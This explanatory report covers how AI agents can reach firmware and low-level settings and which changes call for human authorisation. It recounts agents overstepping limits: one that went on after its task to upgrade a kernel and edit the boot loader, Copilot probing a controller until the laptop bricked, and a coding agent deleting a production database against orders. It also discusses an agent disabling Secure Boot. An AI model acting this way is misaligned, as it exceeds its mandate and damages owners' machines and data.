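# Authorisation controls for AI agents that change firmware and low-level system settings

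## Firmware, low-level settings and how an AI agent reaches them

Claburn reported in *Microsoft has mostly repaired flaw in Surface hardware* (2026) that a Microsoft Surface laptop stopped working after its owner asked Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to adjust the screen's backlight. The failure was in the laptop's firmware, the software that is stored on a device's own chips and runs before or beneath the operating system. Firmware sets up memory and storage, runs the fans, and controls which operating system may load. Most people see it only as the BIOS menu that appears when they press a key during start-up.

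An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands or calling tools, often over many steps. An agent with an administrator's account can change most firmware and low-level settings. A wrong change can lock the owner out of encrypted data, switch off a protection or damage hardware. It can also "brick" the machine, so that it no longer starts and ordinary software cannot repair it. Authorisation controls are the mechanisms and working rules that determine which of these changes an agent may make alone and which need a person's consent.

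### From power-on to operating system

On a modern laptop, the embedded controller, a small processor that handles functions such as power, fans, keyboard and backlight, starts before the main processor. According to Dell's white paper on the security of its business PCs (Dell, 2026), the controller verifies its own firmware and that of the chipset, then releases the chipset, which verifies the BIOS before the main processor executes it. The controller stores its own firmware, and on Dell machines it increasingly also stores BIOS security settings in encrypted form. An update can replace the controller's firmware, and commands from the running system can change what the controller does.

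The BIOS is the firmware that starts the computer and hands control to the operating system. UEFI is the modern standard for this firmware. Dell notes that manufacturers still use "BIOS" for any firmware that starts a PC, although some experts insist that UEFI has replaced the BIOS. The BIOS code is stored in a flash chip on the motherboard, and a firmware update rewrites it.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) divides a UEFI start-up into six phases in its *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025). The firmware first initialises the basic hardware. It then sets up the checks on boot software, brings up storage, graphics and networking, and picks a disk partition to start from. In the fifth phase, a small program on that partition called the boot loader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel starts in the sixth phase. The boot loader, kernel and boot configuration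 are files on a disk, and an administrator can edit or replace them much like other files.

UEFI keeps its settings, such as the boot order, in firmware variables, which are stored in non-volatile memory and so survive a loss of power. A small part of the BIOS stays in memory after the operating system has taken over, and the operating system calls it to change a variable or pass along a firmware update. The firmware can therefore still be changed while the computer is running.

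Four of these variables belong to Secure Boot, the UEFI feature that runs only boot software signed by a trusted key or otherwise listed as trusted. The firmware blocks any boot program that matches a deny list (DBX) and runs the rest only if they match an allow list (DB). Changes to either list must be signed with a Key Exchange Key, and changes to the Key Exchange Keys must be signed with the machine's single Platform Key. An administrator can add or remove entries, replace the keys, or turn Secure Boot off. A bad entry that blocks the only boot loader stops the machine from starting, but if the entry blocks a storage controller, NSA notes that the computer can still start from a different one.

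The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that records what happened during start-up. The firmware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each piece of code or data and adds it to one of the chip's registers. There are only 24 of these in a typical TPM, and the firmware owns numbers 0 to 7, according to the UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*. Adding works by hashing the old contents together with the new measurement:

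new register value = hash(old register value, measurement)

A program therefore cannot write a chosen value into a register, and altering one component changes the final result. Dasharo, an open-source firmware project, describes tying disk decryption to expected register values, so that the chip releases the key only if the start-up matched. The chip cannot distinguish a hostile change from a legitimate one. Windows Latest's *HP admits its latest BIOS update is bricking Windows 11* (2026) explains that if a firmware update alters the Secure Boot keys, the measurements no longer match those that Windows' BitLocker encryption sealed its key against, and the chip does not release the key. The owner then needs a separate recovery key. Dell machines that detect an opened case also record this in a register, which can have the same effect. An administrator can also clear the TPM, which destroys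 the keys inside it.

Servers contain a separate computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators control the server remotely. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2023), describes BMCs as trusted components that operate separately from the server's operating system and firmware, even when the system is shut down. According to Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022), a BMC has its own operating system and network stack. It also stores user accounts, network settings and its own firmware. Administrators can change all of these, and can use the BMC to change much of the rest of the server.

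### Why a command shell is enough

The language model inside an agent only produces text. A surrounding program takes each command the model writes, runs it in a shell (the text interface administrators use to control a computer) and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command. The operating system checks the rights of the account running each command, but not whether a person or a model wrote it.

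People give agents administrator rights for routine tasks such as installing a package or repairing a driver. On an ordinary machine, those rights usually also cover firmware variables, boot configuration and the drivers that communicate with controllers. The agent doesn't need a special tool to reach them. NSA's guide shows administrators how to export the contents of each Secure Boot variable with a single typed command on Windows or Linux. Those commands only read the variables, but the interfaces for writing are also text-based.

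An agent cannot change some settings on its own because they require physical presence, meaning proof that someone is at the machine, such as a key pressed during start-up or a jumper set on the board. Dell lists changing the Secure Boot setting and clearing the TPM among the operations that its BIOS blocks remotely, even with the correct password. Such checks vary a good deal between products. Jack Darcy, the researcher who owned the Surface laptop, told Claburn that devices commonly require a held button or a jumper before they accept arbitrary writes, but that the Surface controller had no such check.

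### Routes to a low-level setting

An agent that already runs on the machine will normally work from inside the operating system. On Linux, a special directory called efivarfs presents each firmware variable as a file, which an administrator can create, modify or delete. Some manufacturers used these variables to store driver data that the firmware needed to start and could not rebuild, so a careless recursive delete could brick a laptop. In *efi: Make efivarfs entries immutable by default*, the developer Peter Jones called these cases firmware bugs but still added a safeguard to Linux, and most of the files now carry a flag that blocks deletion. According to the Linux kernel documentation's page on *efivarfs*, the flag is meant to prevent accidents and can be removed with one command.

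Linux also has a tidier interface for BIOS menu settings, called firmware-attributes, which was added in 2021. Each setting has its own directory, with files for the current value, the default and, where they apply, the permitted values (Linux kernel documentation, 2021). For example, writing "disabled" to the touchscreen's current-value file changes that setting. If the owner has set a BIOS administrator password, the program must supply it first; otherwise, administrator rights are enough.

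Even this interface can cause problems for a program that treats settings as independent. On some Dell machines, turning on Secure Boot also turns off support for older add-in card firmware. Lenovo's firmware lets a program save settings one by one at most 48 times, and clearing the resulting error requires entering the BIOS menu. An agent that tries values in a loop could reach that limit even if no single change was alarming.

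On Windows, manufacturers provide their own tools for similar work. Dell's command suite changes BIOS settings across a fleet and can set the BIOS password remotely. Windows Update delivers new BIOS versions.

The crudest method from inside the system is a raw device command, in which a program sends bytes through a driver straight to a controller. There may be no setting names or list of permitted values, so the program itself has to get the meaning of each byte right. Copilot's scripts used this method on the Surface.

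The remote route goes through the BMC. Programs read and change a server's settings through Redfish, the standard web interface to the BMC, which manufacturers include in products such as HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC. Redfish runs independently of the server's processor, BIOS and operating system, as Mondoo's *Scan Redfish BMCs with cnspec* explains. A caller needs network access to the management port and a valid login. An agent on a laptop can therefore change a server's settings without an account on the server's operating system. Restrictions set in that operating system don't block these requests, because the requests never pass through it.

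Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* notes that an intruder can use a BMC to disable the TPM and Secure Boot, and that management software handles large numbers of servers through BMCs. An agent with a legitimate login and a mistaken plan can use the same functions. Agents can call Redfish through ready-made tools or a shell.

The physical route requires a person to handle the hardware. A flash programmer connects to the memory chip on the motherboard and rewrites its contents directly, bypassing the operating system. TechRadar's *Could this be the end of BIOS-locked laptops?* describes a hobbyist who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help modify the firmware of an HP laptop. The agent did much of the analysis, but the change still required a person with a flash programmer. For now, an agent cannot use this route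 without human help, though the boundary between physical and software access can shift. TechRadar's *'This one just needs a script'* reports that in 2026 researchers from Birmingham and Durham showed that software could rewrite the configuration chips on some consumer memory modules, a kind of attack that had previously required physical access.

### How this layer differs from ordinary files

When an agent breaks a configuration file, the error usually shows up quickly, and the agent can restore the old version. Changes to firmware may not take effect until the machine restarts. The Linux interface has a dedicated file that shows when changes are waiting for a restart, and Microsoft's *Surface Laptop 13-inch 1st Edition update history* tells owners to restart to complete a firmware update. Damage can also stay hidden until a restart, because a controller may keep running from a good copy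 in memory after its stored firmware has been corrupted. An agent that checks its work straight after the change can therefore find nothing wrong and report success. The fault may appear only at the restart, which also ends the agent's session if it runs on that machine.

Firmware changes are also hard to undo. The BIOS persists across installations of the operating system, so wiping the disk and reinstalling does not remove a bad setting, and a disk backup does not contain the old one. Reverting to an earlier version may be impossible. Microsoft states that owners cannot uninstall or revert Surface firmware updates, and Jacobs, in *HP BIOS updates are bricking laptops through Windows Update*, describes rollback as a recurring problem with BIOS changes in general.

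The shell, the vendor's utilities and the agent all need a running operating system, so none of them is available if the machine does not start. If the TPM withholds the disk key, any notes the agent saved about its changes are also out of reach on the locked disk. An administrator can still connect to a server from outside through a working BMC, but a laptop's owner often has only the BIOS menu, if it still appears, or a repair shop.

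### Authorisation, approval and instruction

Authorisation is the right to make a change, and an account can hold it permanently or for one occasion. Approval is a person's recorded consent to one specified change. An agent with an administrator's account has standing authorisation for thousands of changes that nobody has approved. In the Surface case, the account had the rights that the scripts needed, but Darcy had asked only for a different backlight.

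An instruction in a prompt, such as "do not modify firmware", makes the prohibited behaviour less likely but takes no rights away from the account. It works only if the model identifies the command it is about to write as covered by the rule. This is unreliable at this layer, because a firmware write can look like a file deletion or a brightness adjustment.

An enforcement point is a component that permits or blocks a change regardless of the model's reasoning. The operating system can serve as one, as can a BIOS that requires a password or a BMC that checks a login. The protection an enforcement point gives depends on whether the agent can remove it with rights it already has. The flag on efivarfs files blocks deletion, but an agent with administrator rights can clear the flag and try again. A BIOS password stored where the agent cannot read it gives stronger protection, and a start-up prompt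 that waits for a key press requires someone to be physically present.

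## How a changed setting causes harm, and how agents have caused it

A wrong low-level change can stop a machine from starting, leave its encrypted disk locked, switch off a protection unnoticed or damage the hardware. Detailed public accounts exist for only two cases of an AI agent causing harm at this layer, and in both the computer would not start afterwards. Most of the evidence on the other harms comes from security research and from manufacturers' faulty updates, which involved no agents.

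### The machine no longer starts

Each component in the start-up sequence has to find and load the next, so if one fails, nothing after it can run. A failure is harder to repair the earlier it happens in the sequence.

The mildest kind of failure is a break in the files on the disk. If the boot loader's configuration names a kernel that is missing or unsuitable, the firmware still runs and the BIOS menu still opens. Someone with the right skills can start the machine from a USB stick and correct the file, which takes time but no new parts.

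Firmware variables come earlier in the sequence. A wrong boot order, or a Secure Boot deny-list entry that matches the only boot loader, can stop the operating system from loading. On most machines the BIOS menu still works, and restoring the factory settings usually makes them boot again. The laptops that prompted Jones's safeguard in Linux were exceptions, because their firmware could not start once certain variables were missing.

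Corrupted firmware code is the worst case, because the code that would draw the menu or read the USB stick is damaged. Some machines can restore the BIOS from a spare copy, but on others the owner needs a flash programmer or a new motherboard.

Official updates carry this risk too. In June 2026, Framework, a laptop maker, released BIOS 3.20 for its Laptop 13 with Ryzen 7040 processors. It added support for parts such as a haptic touchpad and fixed a wrongly reported battery status. According to Ars Technica's *Framework responds to complaints that BIOS update bricks Ryzen 7040 laptops* (2026), multiple owners were reporting by August that the update had bricked their machines. Some owners may have had little to gain from it, but an agent told to update a laptop would have no obvious reason to skip it.

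Lenovo had similar trouble with the Legion Go, a handheld games console. Pocket Tactics' *After weeks of silence, Lenovo is finally addressing its Legion Go bricking* reports that the company withdrew a BIOS update and promised free repairs. Lenovo reproduced the failure in its European labs without finding the exact cause, and suspected that only certain production batches were vulnerable. If so, the same update can work on one unit and brick another of the same model, so a successful trial on one machine is weaker evidence that an update is safe than it would be for ordinary software.

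### The disk stays encrypted

When a firmware update or a new Secure Boot key changes the TPM measurements, BitLocker requires the 48-digit recovery key the next time the computer starts. Once the owner enters it, Windows normally seals the disk key against the new measurements, and the prompt does not come back.

The harm depends almost entirely on whether the owner can find the recovery key. An owner who has it loses a few minutes, but one who doesn't loses the data for good, because no repair shop can get around the encryption. An agent with administrator rights can check that a recovery key exists, but not whether the owner has a copy anywhere other than on the disk that is about to lock.

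An administrator can avoid the prompt by suspending BitLocker before the update and resuming it afterwards, which Dell recommends as the easiest solution for a group of its business machines. The suspension has to last until the restart, because the prompt still appears if a management policy turns BitLocker back on before then.

The way an update is installed can matter as much as its contents. Dell reports in *System Triggers a BitLocker Recovery After Updating the BIOS to Version 1.2.0* that this version could bring up the recovery screen on three of its laptop models when Windows Update installed it. The problem did not occur when owners used Dell's SupportAssist program or downloaded the update from Dell's website. The most likely explanation is that Dell's own installers suspend BitLocker first. An agent that installs the right file in an unusual way could miss a precaution that the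 normal installer takes silently.

### HP's BIOS updates of April 2026

HP's business customers suffered both of these harms in spring 2026 from ordinary automatic updates, with no AI involved. Jacobs reported that the BIOS updates came through Windows Update marked as critical, so they installed automatically and most owners had little chance to postpone them.

Owners of one laptop, the ZBook Ultra G1a, blamed versions 01.04.03 and 01.04.05. HP (2025) labelled 01.04.03 "Routine" in a release note dated 12 December 2025, so at least one suspect version was months old by April. An administrator or agent could not have told from a "critical" or "routine" label that the update might stop the machine from starting.

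Some machines froze at the HP logo, while others ran their fans at full speed or crashed with a blue screen. Windows Latest attributes the freezes to the way the update rewrote the Secure Boot keys and lists, which may have caused an error during the firmware's first self-test on some hardware. HP at first said only that it was aware of "purported BIOS issues", according to Windows Central's *A recent HP laptop BIOS bug is leaving high-end Windows 11 PCs*. Some owners went back to an older version with HP's network downgrade feature, but according to Jacobs it worked only through HP's own USB-C-to-Ethernet adapter.

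Other machines got past the self-test but required the BitLocker recovery key at every restart, though they worked normally once the owner entered it. One correct entry is normally enough, because Windows then seals the disk key against the new state. These restarts came while Microsoft was replacing its 2011 Secure Boot certificates, which were due to start expiring in June 2026. Windows Latest's *Not Microsoft, but OEMs are quietly bricking Windows 11 PCs* (2026) explains that the replacement stalled halfway on the affected HP machines. Windows passed the new certificates to the firmware, but the firmware failed to store them properly, so the measurements at the next start again did not match the sealed state.

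HP eventually published an advisory covering all its commercial notebooks, desktops and workstations on three versions of Windows 11. HP confirmed that the recovery screen could return even after a user entered the correct key, and that the 2023 certificates might fail to apply. As a workaround, someone had to press F10 during start-up to open the BIOS menu, tick three options that make the firmware accept the newer certificates, then save and restart. Windows could then finish applying the certificates over several more restarts. Administrators who changed these options remotely had to suspend BitLocker across the network first. Windows Latest points out that visiting each machine by hand scales badly even for a modest company.

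Drake University told its staff and students that affected computers were undamaged and had lost no data, and that a technician would restore access. Wherever an IT department held the recovery keys, the harm was probably limited to lost working time and a lot of manual labour. A home user without the key could not have regained access this way.

These updates came from the manufacturer through an official channel, and they still locked people out. The update service had standing authorisation to change the firmware of a very large number of machines, and on most of them no person approved the particular change. An agent with an administrator's account is in much the same position. HP's customers were all running the same few versions, so they could compare symptoms on forums and HP could publish one workaround for everybody. That help isn't available when an agent writes its own change for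 a single machine, because nobody else has seen the resulting failure.

### A protection goes off and nothing breaks

When an agent turns off a security feature, the machine usually keeps working, and it may work better than before. Suppose an owner asks an agent to get an old graphics card or an unsigned driver running. The agent tries several fixes, and turning off Secure Boot works. The agent reports success and the owner sees the card or driver running, but the firmware will now also run boot software that an intruder has tampered with.

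Memory isolation features also depend on BIOS settings. They use the processor's virtualisation support to keep ordinary drivers and attached devices away from sensitive memory, so someone who turns off virtualisation to fix a compatibility problem can turn off the isolation too.

No well-documented case shows an agent turning off Secure Boot to solve a problem, but it would not be surprising. Turning it off is a standard troubleshooting step, and Microsoft publishes instructions for it. If a model's training data includes support pages and forum threads, the step appears there many times, mostly as a fix that worked.

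On a machine with BitLocker, turning off Secure Boot often brings up the recovery screen, because the firmware measures whether Secure Boot is on. The screen acts as an accidental alarm, which an agent removes if it follows the usual advice and suspends BitLocker first. The suspension also weakens protection, because the disk opens without the TPM's check until someone resumes BitLocker. An administrator can set the suspension to last indefinitely.

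HP's workaround also left a step for later. According to Windows Latest, HP recommended that security-conscious users go back into the BIOS menu after the certificates had installed and untick the same options, unless they needed third-party boot loaders. A machine works equally well without this step. People forget such steps, and an agent whose session ended at the restart may have no record that one remains.

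### Wrong voltage and cooling

Most bad settings leave the electronics intact, even when the repair costs as much as a new board, but a bad power setting can damage them. A server's main processor gets its current from voltage regulators, chips that software can adjust over a control bus on the motherboard. The BMC often connects to that bus and can send the regulators a new target voltage.

Zitai Chen and David Oswald of the University of Birmingham tested this on a widely used Supermicro server board in *PMFault* (2023). They found that an intruder with privileged access to the server's software could reach the regulators without touching the machine or knowing the BMC's password. Lowering the voltage made the processor miscalculate, which broke the guarantees of SGX, Intel's technology for running code in protected memory. Raising it beyond the specified range could permanently damage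 the processor and leave the server unusable. Chen and Oswald reported the weaknesses to Supermicro.

PMFault, a deliberate attack on particular boards, showed that software alone can destroy a server processor if the voltage regulator accepts any value it receives. An agent that adjusts voltage to save power or stabilise a machine would be using the same kind of control, though nobody has documented an agent causing this damage by accident.

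Cooling errors usually do less damage. Modern processors slow down and then shut off when they get too hot, so a fan that an agent has fixed at a low speed is more likely to cause poor performance or sudden shutdowns than to destroy the processor. Disks and regulators may lack that protection and can wear out early. The fans in the HP machines ran at full speed, which is safer than running too slowly.

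### The Surface laptop and the backlight

The best-documented firmware accident involving an agent happened on a Surface laptop. Jack Darcy, a security researcher in Australia, had asked Copilot to adjust the backlight. He told Claburn, whose article appeared on 12 June 2026, that Copilot wrote and ran four increasingly aggressive Python scripts to find the values that control the backlight. The scripts sent raw commands to the embedded controller, which is called SAM on Surface devices.

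Copilot had simpler ways to change the screen brightness. Commenters under Slashdot's *Microsoft Surface Flaw Allowed Unprotected Devices To Be Bricked* pointed out that Windows already has a documented programming interface for it. Others suspected that the laptop was running Linux, and the details of the command that the scripts used support them. Darcy quoted its name and number, and both match an interface in Linux's own driver for this controller, as does the 40-byte structure that carries each request.

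According to the Linux kernel documentation's *User-Space EC Interface (cdev)*, such a request contains four single-byte numbers, which identify the part of the controller it addresses and the command to carry out, and an optional block of data called the payload. No field marks the request as a read or a write. That depends on the command number, so a program that doesn't know what the number means can't tell whether the request will read something or change it.

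Error reports from this interface are also easy to misread. The driver returns one code for delivering the request and stores a separate one for the result when the controller runs the command. Delivery can succeed while the command fails, so a script has to check both codes. Even two success codes show only that the controller accepted the command, which could still be a harmful write.

According to the documentation, the interface is for development and debugging, and nobody should rely on it for anything else. Linux does not load the driver automatically. If the scripts did use this driver, Darcy or Copilot must have loaded it manually, and little else prevented an administrator's account from accessing the controller.

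Copilot's script sent an empty payload to each command number in a range, with no information about what the commands did. An empty payload is normal for a read command, which has no data to send, but a write command may treat it as the new value. Darcy told Claburn that at least two write commands received empty payloads and that others stored garbage.

Darcy put much of the blame on how Microsoft numbered the commands. If reads were numbered 1 to 15 and writes 16 to 31, he said, a script could scan safely by staying below 16. In the Surface controller, reads and writes are mixed, so no range is safe to scan. There was also no harmless way to find out the current brightness value first, because that meant scanning the bus, which he said "kills the unit."

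The laptop kept working and seemed healthy to Copilot and Darcy for the rest of the session, because the controller was still running from the intact copy of its firmware in memory. At the next restart, the controller tried to load the corrupted stored copy and failed, and the laptop could not complete its power-on self-test.

Claburn's article describes the damage in two ways. In one passage, the script overwrote the embedded controller's firmware. In another, the probing triggered an update command that overwrote the UEFI and Secure Boot firmware. Both could be true, but it is unclear from the article exactly what was lost.

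#### What Darcy and Microsoft disagree about

Darcy says that the laptop was permanently bricked. It would not start from USB, do a factory reset or open the BIOS menu, and he says that a new motherboard for such a machine can cost hundreds of dollars. Microsoft described a milder problem in a statement that Slashdot reproduces, saying that "a deprecated UEFI interface could trigger a boot loop on some devices", and that this required administrator rights and a machine on which the user had already disabled Secure Boot. A boot loop, in which a computer restarts repeatedly, can sometimes be fixed with software.

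Microsoft and Darcy also seem to differ on how many machines were at risk. Microsoft refers to "some devices". Darcy believed that the fault affected every Surface Laptop from the third to the sixth generation and all three generations of the Surface Book, but not the cheaper Surface Go. Nobody had tested the models with ARM processors.

Microsoft knows how the controller works and can see fault reports from many machines, but it has a commercial reason to describe the fault mildly. Darcy had the broken laptop, but only that one, and the failure had destroyed much of the evidence. Claburn notes that people have complained for years on support forums about Surface devices that would not start, but says he could not tell whether any of those failures had this cause. The safest reading is that commands sent from the running system stopped at least one laptop from starting. Microsoft's actions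 support this, since it spent about 90 days distributing fixes, which it says now cover most of the affected devices.

Microsoft also told Claburn that there was "no realistic attack scenario", because an intruder who already had administrator rights on a machine without Secure Boot could do any number of other things. This argument is sound for intruders but has little bearing on agents. Owners give agents administrator rights on purpose, and people turn off Secure Boot for ordinary reasons such as playing certain games, running Linux or loading custom drivers. Darcy's laptop met both conditions before Copilot wrote its first script, and nobody involved meant any harm.

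The link with Secure Boot also shows how one kind of harm can make another more likely. Secure Boot checks software at start-up and doesn't inspect commands sent to a controller later, so it probably protected indirectly here, by limiting which systems and drivers can load. An owner or agent who had turned it off months earlier would have seen no ill effect until something sent the wrong bytes.

Microsoft is rewriting the controller's firmware in Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors, for its newest business devices. Rust alone would not prevent the same failure, because obeying a valid write command with an empty payload is a design fault that can occur in any language. The firmware would also have to check the payload, or require some proof that a person is present, before storing anything.

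### An agent that kept going after it had finished

The other case is older and did not involve firmware. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted to connect from his laptop to his desktop but did not know the desktop's address on the local network. He asked an agent to find the machine and log in through SSH, the usual tool for working on another computer remotely, then walked away and forgot about it.

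Neowin's *rogue ai goes admin mode installs updates* quotes Shlegeris's account of the incident. He wrote that he came back ten minutes later to find that the agent had located the desktop, logged in and carried on. It had looked over the system and begun upgrading software, including the Linux kernel. The package manager, which installs updates, was slow, so the agent investigated why. When the upgrade finished and the machine still did not have the new kernel, the agent edited the configuration of GRUB, the boot loader. Shlegeris had noticed by then, but wrote that he was "amused enough to just let it continue", and that the computer no longer booted.

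Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* explains that the agent logged in with stored SSH keys, so it needed no password, and that the account could run any command as an administrator. Shlegeris had set up the keys and administrator rights for his own convenience, as many Linux users do, and the agent had the same rights as soon as it logged in.

It is plausible, though only a guess, that the agent moved from the upgrade to the boot loader because it thought the upgrade had failed. On Linux the old kernel normally keeps running until the next restart, so a check straight after an upgrade shows the old version. An agent that mistakes this for a failed upgrade will look for a fault, and the boot loader is a natural place to look. If that happened here, a restart alone might have been enough to load the new kernel.

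The damage was milder than Darcy's because someone with a USB stick can normally correct a boot loader's configuration. Shlegeris also had a second computer and the expertise to understand what had happened. The same edit would have been much harder to undo on a rented server in another country, or on the only computer in a small office.

### Separating the causes

Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents do this. Each rests mainly on the account of one specialist, who understood the problem and had a reason to publish it. An ordinary owner whose laptop fails to start the day after an agent worked on it may blame the hardware. Nobody has published a count of the low-level changes that agents make without trouble, so even a complete list of accidents would not give a rate.

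Agents have done better-known damage in incidents that didn't involve firmware. HotHardware's *Microsoft Warns Windows 11 AI Agents May Hallucinate Or Even Install Malware* reports that Replit's coding agent deleted a production database after its user had told it to leave production alone, that Google's Gemini CLI destroyed files while reorganising folders, and that a user said Google's Antigravity had wiped an entire drive. Like Copilot, the Gemini agent acted on a mistaken understanding of the system and carried on, which makes Copilot's behaviour harder to treat as a freak event.

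Shlegeris had asked his agent only for a connection, and everything it did after logging in went beyond that task. A check that compared each command with the request would have had a good chance of stopping the agent, because upgrading a kernel has nothing to do with finding a computer on a network.

The same check would probably have passed every one of Copilot's scripts, because Darcy wanted the backlight changed and Copilot wrote them to find it. Copilot kept to the purpose of the request, but its method was to guess at an interface it did not understand. Guessing is often reasonable on a computer, because most programs return an error and change nothing when they receive a meaningless request. A controller that accepts any value returns no such error. Better documentation might have saved the laptop, but it would not have helped Shlegeris, whose agent was using a package manager and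 a boot loader that have been thoroughly documented for years.

Both accidents were worse because the effects of the changes were not immediately visible. Copilot's scripts grew more aggressive while the laptop still seemed fine, and the GRUB edit could not have a visible effect until the desktop restarted. A more capable model might guess less, but it would still get no feedback between the change and the restart. HP's customers faced the same delay with no agent involved, since their updates appeared to install normally.

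All three cases also lacked a gate between the decision to make a change and the change itself. The Surface controller stored whatever it received, the desktop required no password for administrator commands, and Windows Update installed the BIOS without prompting most owners. Shlegeris was watching the agent and let it carry on, so having a person nearby was no substitute for a gate. A gate at any of these points would have had an effect regardless of how good the reasoning behind the change was. If the desktop had required a password, the agent would have had to stop at its first upgrade and ask Shlegeris for it.

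## Which changes should require a person's authorisation

An agent should need a person's approval before it makes a low-level change that software cannot reliably undo, that weakens a protection, or that affects many machines at once. It should not be able to make a few changes at all, such as clearing the TPM or removing a BIOS password. Other changes can go ahead with or without a log entry, because people who are prompted to approve every small adjustment soon stop reading the prompts. Published guidance supports this general approach, but very little of it deals with firmware.

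### The joint guidance of May 2026

The guidance with the most official backing is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote it, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

The agencies want the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, to decide when the agent needs approval. This is good advice for firmware and low-level settings, since an agent that misunderstands a command will probably also misjudge whether to ask about it. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring a person's prior approval for any high-impact action. Their examples of actions where an error has serious consequences are "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". They accept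 agreement among several agents for moderate-stakes actions, but high-stakes actions also need a person's approval. They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

One risk they describe is that an agent whose goal is to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Anyone could turn the updates back on in seconds, so a rule that covered only irreversible damage would miss this. In another scenario, a malicious employee asks an update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its account has the rights to do so.

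The guidance does not mention firmware. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this rules out giving an agent an administrator's account, and without one an agent could make hardly any firmware changes that would need a rule. Many owners give agents administrator accounts anyway, so those owners need more specific guidance.

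IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital technology and media, also wants human approval at important checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the oversight still works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every step of a long task and suggests relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. Relaxing approval this way suits frequent actions with quick feedback better than firmware changes. An agent that breaks a machine in one of every hundred changes, on average, would still have more than a one-in-three chance of completing its first hundred changes without breaking any.

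### A hardware rule for coding agents

aiwg's *Hardware Safety*, a rule written as a text file of about 50 lines, is much more specific. The aiwg software package copies rules like this one into the folders that coding agents such as Claude Code and Copilot read. The rule covers the TPM, disk encryption, the boot chain, firmware, partition tables and RAID arrays (groups of disks that work as one).

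The procedure has two phases. The agent first records the current state, works out what depends on it, and presents the change to the operator as a plan without ready-made commands. It may act only after the operator explicitly confirms. Every approved change also needs a written recovery path before it begins, and the agent must state if recovery would require access to the hardware. Each destructive operation needs its own confirmation, so the operator cannot approve a whole class of them in advance. aiwg's *LUKS/TPM2 Dual-Phase Validation* extends the procedure to Linux disk encryption, where one missing passphrase slot can lock the owner out of all the data.

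The research phase and the written recovery path are sensible and take little effort. The list of protected commands is less convincing, because Copilot's scripts on the Surface laptop used none of the listed tools, which flash firmware, delete boot entries or clear the TPM. The rule also covers "equivalents" of those commands, but the agent has to recognise an equivalent when it writes one.

The file describes a violation as a hard stop, but it is only an instruction, so a separate enforcement point would have to block the action. The ban on batch approval works on one workstation, but an administrator with 2,000 servers would face 2,000 prompts for the same change.

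### Labels for what an agent can undo

Other designers label actions in advance by how reversible they are. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a Microsoft research system, the developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, while scrolling a page never does. Button clicks can have very different effects, so a language model judges each one. In a study with 12 users, half thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart, though several wanted it for payments.

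Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes, each with a default policy:

| Class | Meaning | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
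| R4 | Irreversible | Never act alone |

Changes to access, credentials, availability or a device's physical state all belong in R3. Most firmware changes would therefore need approval every time.

Under their definition, a change is "restorable" only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the right to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. A change to the boot order appears to meet these conditions if the agent has saved the old order. But if the new order stops the machine from starting, the agent can't run the command that would restore the old one.

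Waghmare and Sufi also tested several undo procedures and found gaps. In Git, a tool for tracking versions of files, the documented way to undo a commit lost information if a merge was in progress. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created restored the original state but also erased a row that someone had added since. They conclude that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. Resetting a BIOS to its factory settings has the same drawback, because it erases every setting the owner had chosen along with the agent's mistake.

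The labels are also hard to assign consistently. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and matched the registry on only 75 of 148 tools. Most of the ratings that differed were stricter than the registry's. The protocol also lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and these hints led to a different class for 118 of 481 tools. Nobody has established which labels are correct. No single label could be correct for a command shell, since an agent can use it to read a temperature or to flash the BIOS.

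*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that labels each tool by the parts of the computer and network it can touch, instead of relying on the developer's label. A tool runs without review if the system can undo its effects. A tool with permanent effects also runs without review if a person limited its reach beforehand, for example to certain websites. By default, another language model reviews every shell command, and the system refers the command to a person only if the two models still disagree after a short exchange.

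Exempting firmware changes from authorisation on the grounds of limited reach would be a mistake. Permission to send commands to a single embedded controller is about as narrow as a permission can be, but it is still enough to brick a laptop.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks changes to permissions and infrastructure above payments, even though financial firms have reason to worry most about payments. On its scale of twelve kinds of action, moving funds is ninth, changing access or infrastructure is eleventh, and delegating work or credentials to another agent is twelfth.

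### Six tests for a low-level change

Reversibility is the right starting point, but for firmware it depends on details that a label on a tool leaves out. Six questions bring most of them in:

1. Can software undo the change?
2. Does recovery depend on the part that the agent is changing?
3. Does the change weaken a protection, including one that limits the agent?
4. How many machines does it touch?
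5. How late does a failure show?
6. Is the interface documented?

Software can undo a change if the agent knows the old value and has a command that writes it back. This is possible for a fan curve but not for a cleared TPM.

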